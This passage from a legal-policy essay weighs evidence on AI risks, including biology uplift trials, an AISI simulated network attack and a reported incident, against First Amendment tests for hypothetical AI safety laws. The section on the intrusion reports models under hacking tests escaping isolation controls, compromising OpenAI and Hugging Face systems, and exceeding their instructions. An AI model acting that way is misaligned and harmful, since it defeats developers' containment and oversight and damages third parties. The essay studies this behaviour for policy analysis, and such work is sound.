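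The researchers did not assign these users their habits, though. A bereavement or a move to a new city could both reduce someone's contact with friends and lead them to rely on a chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original group also dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who left. A judge could discount this survey for the same reason that Callahan discounted Gentile's. A state defending a law about minors would also need to show that the results hold for minors.

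### Attacks on a simulated network

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but not what people do with it. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps. It estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. When the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

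A test like this needs no control group to show that a model has an ability, since one success is enough. Measuring how reliable the model is takes many more attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as three against six more than a third of the time, so the scores are poor evidence that the newer version is better. The longer trend is clearer. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

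The simulation only partly represents a real attack. AISI noted that the testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it access to vulnerable networks (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). The result does not show whether the model would get into a well-defended company, or whether it would attack anyone without instructions.

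The test also provides little evidence about marginal risk. Skilled people can already carry out the same attack, but AI might make it faster and cheaper, and let unskilled people do it. To measure that, researchers would have to give the model to one group of unskilled people and ordinary hacking tools to another, similar to the comparison Hong's team made for biology.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

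An incident in July 2026 resolved part of what the simulation left open. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company was testing for hacking ability got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

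The harm in this evidence has already happened, so nobody has to infer it statistically from a laboratory measure. Investigators can trace an intrusion through a computer system step by step, but nobody can trace a particular playground fight to a particular game. The usual comparison with existing tools also works differently here, because although people break into companies all the time, the models in this case went beyond what anyone had asked of them.

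One incident cannot show how often similar ones will happen. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, in tests meant to bring out their hacking ability, and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. The intrusion is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of a model during testing, but much weaker evidence about the products the public uses. It also was not a catastrophe of the kind described in the RAISE Act.

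### How the two bodies of evidence differ

The table compares the AI evidence with the experiments on violent games.

| Evidence | Does it show causation? | Size of the effect | More than existing tools produce? | Does the measure stand for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent game experiments | Yes, if the games were otherwise alike | Small and disputed | Disputed for television | Weakly |
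| Biology in the laboratory | The design can | None detected, but a moderate one is possible | No gain detected over the internet | Partly |
| Biology at a computer | Probably | About four times the accuracy | Yes, compared with the internet | Weakly |
| Persuasion experiments | Yes | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 months later | Yes, compared with expert persuaders | Well for opinions, less well for votes |
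| Companion chatbot trial | The design can | None detected on loneliness | Compared only with word games | Partly, since use was light |
| Companion chatbot survey | No | A link with lower wellbeing | Not tested | Fairly well |
| Simulated network attack | It shows an ability | Success in 3, then 6, of 10 attempts | Not tested for unskilled attackers | Partly |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes, by direct observation | One incident | The models exceeded their instructions | It was a real harm |

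The complaint that nobody has demonstrated causation therefore applies to the survey of AI companion users, but not to AI's short-term effect on opinions or to the claim that a model can break into another company's computers.

Catastrophic AI risks are harder to study directly than the harm California alleged. Millions of children had played violent games by 2011, so researchers could look for increased aggression in the children themselves. Nobody has yet used AI to cause a mass-casualty epidemic, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to see whether someone could. Researchers have to study the steps involved in causing one separately, then judge what the results imply for the whole.

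Small effects can multiply in such a chain. Suppose an attack has four steps and AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to complete each one, the central estimate from Hong's pooled analysis. If the steps are independent, the beginner becomes about 3.8 times as likely to complete all four (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). But if beginners almost never complete one of the steps, and AI doesn't help with it, the overall chance remains very low. Hong's team estimated that AI made people only about 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, so the trial showed no sign of this multiplication, but it was too small to rule it out.

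When the risk is a catastrophe, a reassuring average result is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for games. The worry about games was a small effect on many players, whereas a single success with a biological weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A trial with 77 people using AI cannot detect something that only one user in 10,000 could do.

AI models also change faster than researchers can test them. METR noted that developers released four new frontier models while the biology trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and nearly six years passed between the governor signing the law in *Brown* and the Supreme Court ruling on it. A finding that models cannot do something may therefore be out of date before a judge reads it, while a finding that they can is likely to hold for later models unless developers add safeguards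 that stop them.

Finally, a psychologist could buy a violent game and study it without asking the manufacturer, whereas AI developers decide who may test a model before its release or without its safeguards, and they hold the records of what it did. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Industry is also involved in independent research. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund the biology trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

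Governments can restrict access too. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind their results but only 24 of their nearly 19,000 conversations, because AISI does not let its researchers share transcripts that may contain personal details or help someone train a more persuasive model. Critics can therefore check the team's calculations, but not whether it correctly classified the claims in most of the conversations.

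## Would disputed evidence of AI risk be enough to uphold a law?

No court has decided whether evidence of catastrophic AI risk can justify a limit on speech. To see how a court would treat that evidence under each test, suppose a state passes a biology law and a testing law.

The biology law bars companies from offering the public an AI model that gives detailed instructions for making any of 20 listed viruses or bacteria. The law is content-based because an official has to read a model's answer to know whether the company broke it. The example assumes that the First Amendment protects the answer, although some scholars disagree.

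The testing law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of the content they produce. Before releasing one, the developer must test whether it can help with a biological attack or break into computer networks, and must keep the results for state inspectors. The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft. A court might find that some of these tests depend on content, but in this example the law is assumed to be content-neutral.

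### The biology law under the majority's test

The state could easily show that preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest. In *Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the effects in California's studies partly because they were "minuscule", a description that would not fit thousands of deaths.

An "actual problem" would be much harder to show, because nobody has yet caused an epidemic with a model's help. The state could instead define the problem as the dangerous help that models give now, and cite the finding by Zhang and colleagues that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners without it. The industry would reply with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit from AI but was too small to rule out a large one. Because the state bears the risk of uncertainty, this inconclusive result would not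 help it.

A model's instructions also harm nobody until an attacker chooses to use them, whereas California claimed that games changed the children who played them. A judge could therefore doubt a direct causal link even if the instructions work. Salib and his co-authors suggest a way around this in Lawfare. They note that the Supreme Court has long allowed restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime or that materially assists foreign terrorists, and they think hazardous AI capabilities would almost certainly qualify. But these exceptions apply more clearly to a person who knowingly helps an attacker than to a company whose model answers a stranger's question. A law that covered only answers to users who reveal that they want to hurt people would fit the exceptions better, but attackers could avoid it by hiding their plans.

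The biology law is also underinclusive if it leaves the same instructions available in journals, textbooks and search results. The state could argue that a model is worse because it answers follow-up questions and helps a beginner correct mistakes. It would need evidence of marginal risk to prove this, and the two biology studies support different conclusions.

Open models leave a larger gap. If the law covered only models that companies run on their own servers, an attacker could download an open one and remove its safeguards. If the law also banned the release of unsafe open models, people would still have the copies they had downloaded. Each change that closes a gap also restricts more speech. If the state extended the ban to journals and search engines, it would be censoring biologists, and a court would probably find the law too broad.

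Exempting vaccine researchers would be easier to defend in court than California's exemption for relatives was, because the law could require companies to verify that a user works at a recognised laboratory.

The state would also have to address the filters that some developers already use to block dangerous requests. The majority in *Brown* thought the games industry's ratings left only a "modest gap", and filters that blocked 99 of every 100 dangerous requests would leave a much smaller one. But the smaller gap could still matter more, because one extra set of usable instructions could lead to a disaster, while one extra game sale makes little difference to the country.

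The state would still have to prove that voluntary filters are ineffective. It could test them on many models, including open ones. It could also cite Alito's point that an industry may police itself less carefully once the threat of regulation is gone. If a court struck down the biology law because companies already filter requests, the ruling would remove one of their reasons to keep filtering.

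Finally, a challenger could propose measures that do not restrict speech, such as requiring companies that sell DNA to check their customers and orders. The state would have to show that these measures would not work well enough, and on the present evidence it would probably lose.

### The testing law under *Turner*

Under intermediate scrutiny, the state need only have an important interest and draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. The Lawfare essay calls preventing a catastrophe "undoubtedly" a substantial interest, since the Supreme Court has said the same of keeping broadcast television available and preventing petty crime.

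The harm must still be "real, not merely conjectural". The Hugging Face intrusion is the state's best evidence, because it has already happened. The British government's tests of attacks on a simulated network show that more than one developer's models have this ability. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, but a legislature could reasonably infer from Zhang's study that the danger is worth testing for. Hong's trial would not defeat that inference, because a judge applying *Turner* does not decide which study is right.

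Under intermediate scrutiny, leaving out smaller models would weaken the state's case less than leaving out cartoons weakened California's in *Brown*. Courts applying that test mainly ask whether a law burdens too much speech, and a high threshold reduces the burden. The state should still be able to explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations, since a smaller model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a larger one that writes advertisements.

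Under intermediate scrutiny, a state could argue that the testing law places little burden on developers who already test their models voluntarily, much as the government in *Turner* showed that few cable systems had had to drop any programming. The same fact would hurt the state under strict scrutiny, because a challenger could say that voluntary testing makes the law unnecessary.

If a court found the testing law content-based and applied the majority's test, the outcome would be uncertain. The state could cite the Hugging Face intrusion as an actual problem. It could also argue that voluntary precautions had failed, since OpenAI was running its own tests when the models got out. But the fact that the models got out during testing complicates the case for requiring more tests. The law would need to say how developers must isolate a model while testing whether it can attack other computers.

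The biology law would have a good chance under *Turner* too, but a court would apply that test only if it accepted that a model's answers deserve less protection than a person's speech. The state could then rely on Zhang's study and on experts who believe the danger is real. It would have to keep the list of viruses and bacteria short so that the law did not block much ordinary biology.

### The two laws under Breyer's approach

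Breyer would ask whether each law's harm to speech is "out of proportion to the benefits". The testing law would probably meet this standard because developers could still release models that express any opinion.

Breyer's dissent supports the biology law less than it first seems to. He treated the protection of children as a special category in which government has more power to limit speech, but the biology law would also restrict adults, and parents could not override it. On the other hand, very few people need detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus. Breyer also observed that courts can deny protection to something as narrow as falsely shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre without creating a whole category of unprotected speech.

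Breyer would have less expert agreement to rely on than he had from the medical associations in *Brown*. When AI experts disagree, a judge who defers to them must first choose which ones to believe. Breyer might leave that choice to the legislature, as long as it had substantial evidence. His decision on the biology law would then depend on how much harm the law could be expected to prevent.

| | Majority's test in *Brown* | *Turner* | Breyer's weighing |
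|---|---|---|---|
| Biology law | Probably fails, because the evidence of added danger is ambiguous and other sources remain | Probably survives, but only if a court gives AI answers less protection | Depends on the chance and size of the harm |
| Testing law | Does not apply if the law is content-neutral, and is uncertain if a court disagrees | Probably survives | Probably survives |

### A small chance of a very large loss

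The figures in this calculation are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. Suppose an epidemic started with a model's help would kill one million people, and three experts disagree about the chance of it happening in a given year. The expected loss is the average number of deaths a year over a very long period, calculated by multiplying that chance by one million. Suppose also that a law would reduce the chance by a fifth, and that the state values each life saved at $10 million.

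| Chance of the epidemic in a year | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths the law prevents | Value of the law a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | $200 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | $20 million |

The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, but the disagreement may not affect the decision. If the testing law cost $100 million a year, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance was above 1 in 20,000. The experts who say 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would both support it, and only the expert who says 1 in 100,000 would object. A legislature could therefore ask experts whether the chance is above 1 in 20,000, which may be easier than estimating the chance itself.

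The calculation is harder for the biology law because its main harm is to speech. Nobody can reliably put a value on a student's unanswered question or a scientist's delayed project. A judge would have to decide whether preventing 200 expected deaths a year, or two, justifies those losses.

Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve the problem. The three estimates of expected deaths average 370, but about 90 per cent of that comes from the most worried expert. Without that expert, the average falls to 55. A challenger would argue that a legislature could justify almost any law by finding one sufficiently alarmed witness.

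The problem is worse for extinction. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives. That is larger than any figure in the table, even though the chance is a thousandth of the most worried expert's estimate. No experiment could distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, yet the expected loss would differ by a factor of 1,000. A judge who used such figures would need some minimum standard of evidence for the probability itself.

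Breyer's approach allows both the calculation and the minimum. He could weigh a reduction in expected deaths against the harm to speech, and his demand for substantial evidence would exclude a guessed probability. But he made no such calculation in *Brown*, and the associations he relied on had found a "significant risk", a phrase that may not cover a chance of 1 in 10,000.

The Supreme Court once came close to adopting expected loss as a rule. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. Four justices endorsed weighing "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the restriction on speech. The case is also a warning about this approach, because the leaders went to prison for advocacy even though the feared revolution was very unlikely. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio*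 (1969), the government has been able to punish advocacy of crime only when it amounts to incitement.

The majority in *Brown* did not discuss small chances of large harms, and it is unclear where an estimate of such a chance would fit in its test. The state cannot prove the "actual problem" in advance if that means the epidemic itself. If it means a present risk of an epidemic, the state might prove it by showing that every credible estimate is high enough to justify the law. But Scalia did not say how high an estimate must be, and he criticised the idea that government may limit speech on the basis of "interest balancing". A judge who followed him closely might agree that the expected loss is large and still find that the state had not proved an actual problem.

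### Extinction, safety laws and predicted harms

In May 2023, hundreds of public figures signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI. Kogan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, argues that this risk is "minimally actionable" for regulators because the First Amendment protects the output of advanced AI systems in many important cases, and these systems are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify overriding that protection. Kogan sees this as an advantage of the First Amendment, because it prevents unnecessary regulation of "speculative risks" and lets the country benefit from the technology.

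The argument is strong against the biology law. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that the risk is serious, so Kogan does not have to prove that it is tiny. A signed warning would not be enough, because it shows that the signers are worried but not what evidence persuaded them. Barthold adds the historical argument that Scalia made about comics and films, calling the alarm over AI the latest in a long line of panics about new communications technologies. But AI could break into computers, which none of the earlier media could do, so the alarm over it could be justified even if every earlier panic was mistaken.

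Kogan's argument is weaker against the testing law, which does not restrict any particular output. A state could also defend that law without relying on the risk of extinction, by pointing to intrusions into computer networks, which have already happened, and to epidemics far short of extinction.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, agrees with much of Kogan's analysis of strict scrutiny. He thinks some narrow safety laws might survive it, given what is at stake, but that success would be uncertain and that narrowing a law to survive would make it much less effective at preventing harm. He thinks a law has to limit dangerous outputs broadly and take effect well before they cause harm if it is to prevent a catastrophe, and that such laws "would struggle" under the strictest tests.

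Salib and Kogan disagree mainly about whether those tests apply. Salib thinks nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers. If that is right, courts would use more lenient tests and lawmakers would have "significant, but not limitless, discretion". A state that wants to pass the biology law therefore depends heavily on Salib being right, while a state that passes only the testing law depends on it less.

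When legislators were worried about the internet, Benjamin (2000) asked in *Proactive Legislation and the First Amendment* how courts should treat laws that limit speech to prevent a future harm. Acting early can be effective because an industry has not yet settled into habits that a law must undo. But if the law works, nobody will know whether the harm would have occurred without it. Benjamin therefore proposed that courts presume such laws invalid unless a court finds for itself that substantial and effectively irreparable harm is likely.

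Under this rule, the judge does not defer to the legislature's forecast. Benjamin trusted neither judges nor legislators to predict the future, and preferred to allow a restriction on speech only if both were convinced it was needed. The rule is stricter than the one in *Turner*, where the Court deferred to Congress's forecast.

Benjamin's exception usefully separates AI risks. If flattery from chatbots harms children, researchers can measure the harm and legislators can respond, although some children will have suffered in the meantime. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, the proof will come only when people die. The biology law therefore addresses the kind of harm the exception covers, but the state would still have to show that the harm is likely. If "likely" means more than a 50 per cent chance, none of the three invented experts would support the law. A court could accept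 a lower chance when the harm is worse, but it would then be weighing expected losses again.

The testing law might avoid the presumption. Benjamin meant it for laws that single out the production or communication of speech. He thought even a limit on working hours written only for internet companies might count as ordinary economic regulation, because it has nothing to do with expression. A rule about protecting servers from thieves is similar, but a rule about testing a model's answers is closer to the speech that concerned him.

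### The cost of waiting for proof

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, addresses the same problem outside free speech law. It argues that scientific evidence should guide legislators and that legislation should help produce more of it. It favours measures such as testing models before release, disclosing more about them and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

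Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can lead governments to focus on harms that are easy to measure and completely neglect some that are new, rare or hidden inside companies. They pointed out that people had used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They proposed that AI regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

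The two papers differ more in emphasis than in their recommendations, since both call for laws that generate evidence. The warning about tobacco applies only partly to *Brown*. Taxing cigarettes or limiting where people smoke does not restrict speech, so a government can do either without satisfying strict scrutiny. The First Amendment raises the standard of proof for censorship because officials may exaggerate a danger to suppress ideas they dislike. Scalia likewise worried that the ideas in violent games, rather than their "objective effects", might be the real reason for restricting them.

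That reason is weaker for the biology law, since few people think instructions for making a virus express an unpopular opinion. A high standard is also more dangerous here, because people could die while the state waits for better evidence. But a state might stretch the law to cover arguments about vaccines or the origin of a pandemic, subjects on which officials do have opinions to defend. A court has less reason to suspect censorship the more closely the law describes a laboratory procedure.

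The testing law is the kind of evidence-gathering measure that both papers favour. Courts would also review it under a more lenient standard, so a state would not have to prove that a model is dangerous before requiring its developer to test whether it is.

### The national security analogy

A state defending the biology law would cite *Holder*, where the Supreme Court accepted the government's "informed judgment" that even peaceful advice could help terrorist groups. If such a judgment was enough to restrict lessons in international law, it might seem more than enough to restrict lessons in making a virus.

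The comparison with *Holder* is partly apt, because both laws try to stop dangerous people from getting help. But the ban in *Holder* covered only support for designated foreign groups, and it left people free to discuss the same subjects independently. The biology law would stop a model from giving the instructions to anyone. A law that barred companies from knowingly serving members of a terrorist group would be a closer parallel.

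The government in *Holder* also had expertise in foreign affairs that judges lack. Congress could claim similar expertise if it passed the biology law on the advice of intelligence agencies. A state legislature would find this harder, and most of its evidence would come from published experiments. A judge can read an experiment such as Hong's trial, so the case for deferring to the government on secret information does not apply to it.

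Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the example of nuclear weapons instead. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. They note that governments usually act after a disaster, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They think a dangerous AI system might leave no chance to act afterward. They compare a licensing scheme for models to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and they compare a scheme for keeping AI research secret to the Atomic Energy Act.

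Their history of nuclear secrecy shows how much a single fact can matter. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. An industry lawyer could use the same story against the biology law, because the physicists kept the secret voluntarily and much of the basic science behind the bomb was already public, as much of the biology is now.

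It is also hard to know how much legal secrecy achieved after the war. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no private group is publicly known to have one. But a bomb needs uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and governments control those materials closely. Weapons spread slowly while the secrecy laws were in force, but that correlation doesn't show that the laws slowed the spread. Mark and Scher themselves say the success of secrecy may be indirect.

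They think courts would probably allow a licensing scheme for releasing models if developers had proper procedures for contesting a refusal. They are less confident that courts would allow secrecy rules for research. Stopping a scientist from publishing is a prior restraint, and they say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An epidemic with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening would be irreparable if it happened, but the threat is not immediate. So even with the nuclear analogy, the government would still have to prove the danger, at least when it wants to silence researchers.

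### Is better evidence obtainable?

Alito feared that states might be unable to obtain the evidence *Brown* required. For a rare catastrophe, part of the difficulty is the size of the trial needed. Suppose one beginner in 10,000 could make a dangerous virus with a model's help. Researchers would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, so a trial of 30,000 would cost about $370 million at the same rate per person.

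Other evidence is easier to get. Researchers can repeat Hong's trial with newer models and more participants, test trained biologists as well as beginners, and measure how often company filters fail. The testing law would require developers to produce any of this evidence they hold. The state could therefore learn a lot about whether models help with each step of an attack, but very little directly about how likely an attack is.

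Courts have sometimes accepted less proof when they thought better evidence was out of reach, as in *Holder* and *Williams-Yulee*. A state defending the biology law would ask for the same treatment. The industry would answer that the case is more like *Brown*, since researchers have already run a relevant experiment and found no clear benefit from AI. The state's best reply would be to accept a high standard of proof on whether models help people complete the dangerous steps, which experiments can test, and ask for deference only on how likely someone is to attempt an attack. The Court did not divide the state's burden this way in *Brown*, but nothing in that case required it to consider doing so.

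### Building a legislative record

California's legislature relied mainly on existing studies by a small group of psychologists, and the state changed its account of the harm once in court. A legislature considering the biology law should instead define the harm at the start and collect evidence about it. Its studies should include the people the law would affect, such as beginners and trained biologists, because judges in cases about children objected to studies of adults.

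The legislature could also ask researchers with no stake in the outcome to run the experiments, register their plans in advance and publish whatever they find. It should invite critics to testify, put the unfavourable studies in the record and explain why it gave them less weight. Leaving out Hong's trial would make it look as if the legislature were hiding evidence. Building this record before the vote would also avoid Scalia's complaint that most of the studies Breyer relied on were outside the record.

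| Objection in *Brown* | What the record could contain | Would it answer the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| The studies show correlation | Randomised experiments on each step of an attack | Yes for the steps, but not for the whole catastrophe |
| The effects are small | The size of AI's contribution and the harm it could lead to | Probably, if AI makes a clear difference to a dangerous step |
| Other media have the same effects | Comparisons with search engines, textbooks and open models | Only if models prove more useful to an attacker |
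| The law leaves other sources alone | Reasons for starting with AI models, and a plan for the rest | Partly |
| Voluntary measures are good enough | Independent tests of company filters | Yes, if they reveal serious failures |
| Ambiguous proof will not suffice | The range of expert estimates, and the lowest chance at which the law is worthwhile | Unclear |

Posner suggested that a city might defend its ordinance by saying it had to start somewhere, and a state with a plan for dealing with the other sources could at least make that argument. Scalia was less tolerant of gaps in a law's coverage, so the state should not expect the plan to be enough by itself. If its experiments show that AI models give the most help, the state could explain that this is why they come first.

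Even a strong evidentiary record cannot fix a badly designed law. If the biology law exempted anyone who claimed to be a scientist, better evidence about viruses would make the exemption look more careless. If it covered ordinary university biology, proof that one procedure is dangerous would not justify restricting the rest. The legislature could also require itself to review the law every two years, because a study of one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next. Such a review would stop a restriction from outlasting the evidence for it, without lowering the standard of proof.

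The state would do better to pass the testing law first. A court would require less evidence to uphold it, and the results would show whether models give attackers more help than they can get elsewhere. The state can add those results to the record for a biology law if models do give more help, but otherwise it will have lost its best argument for restricting what models say.
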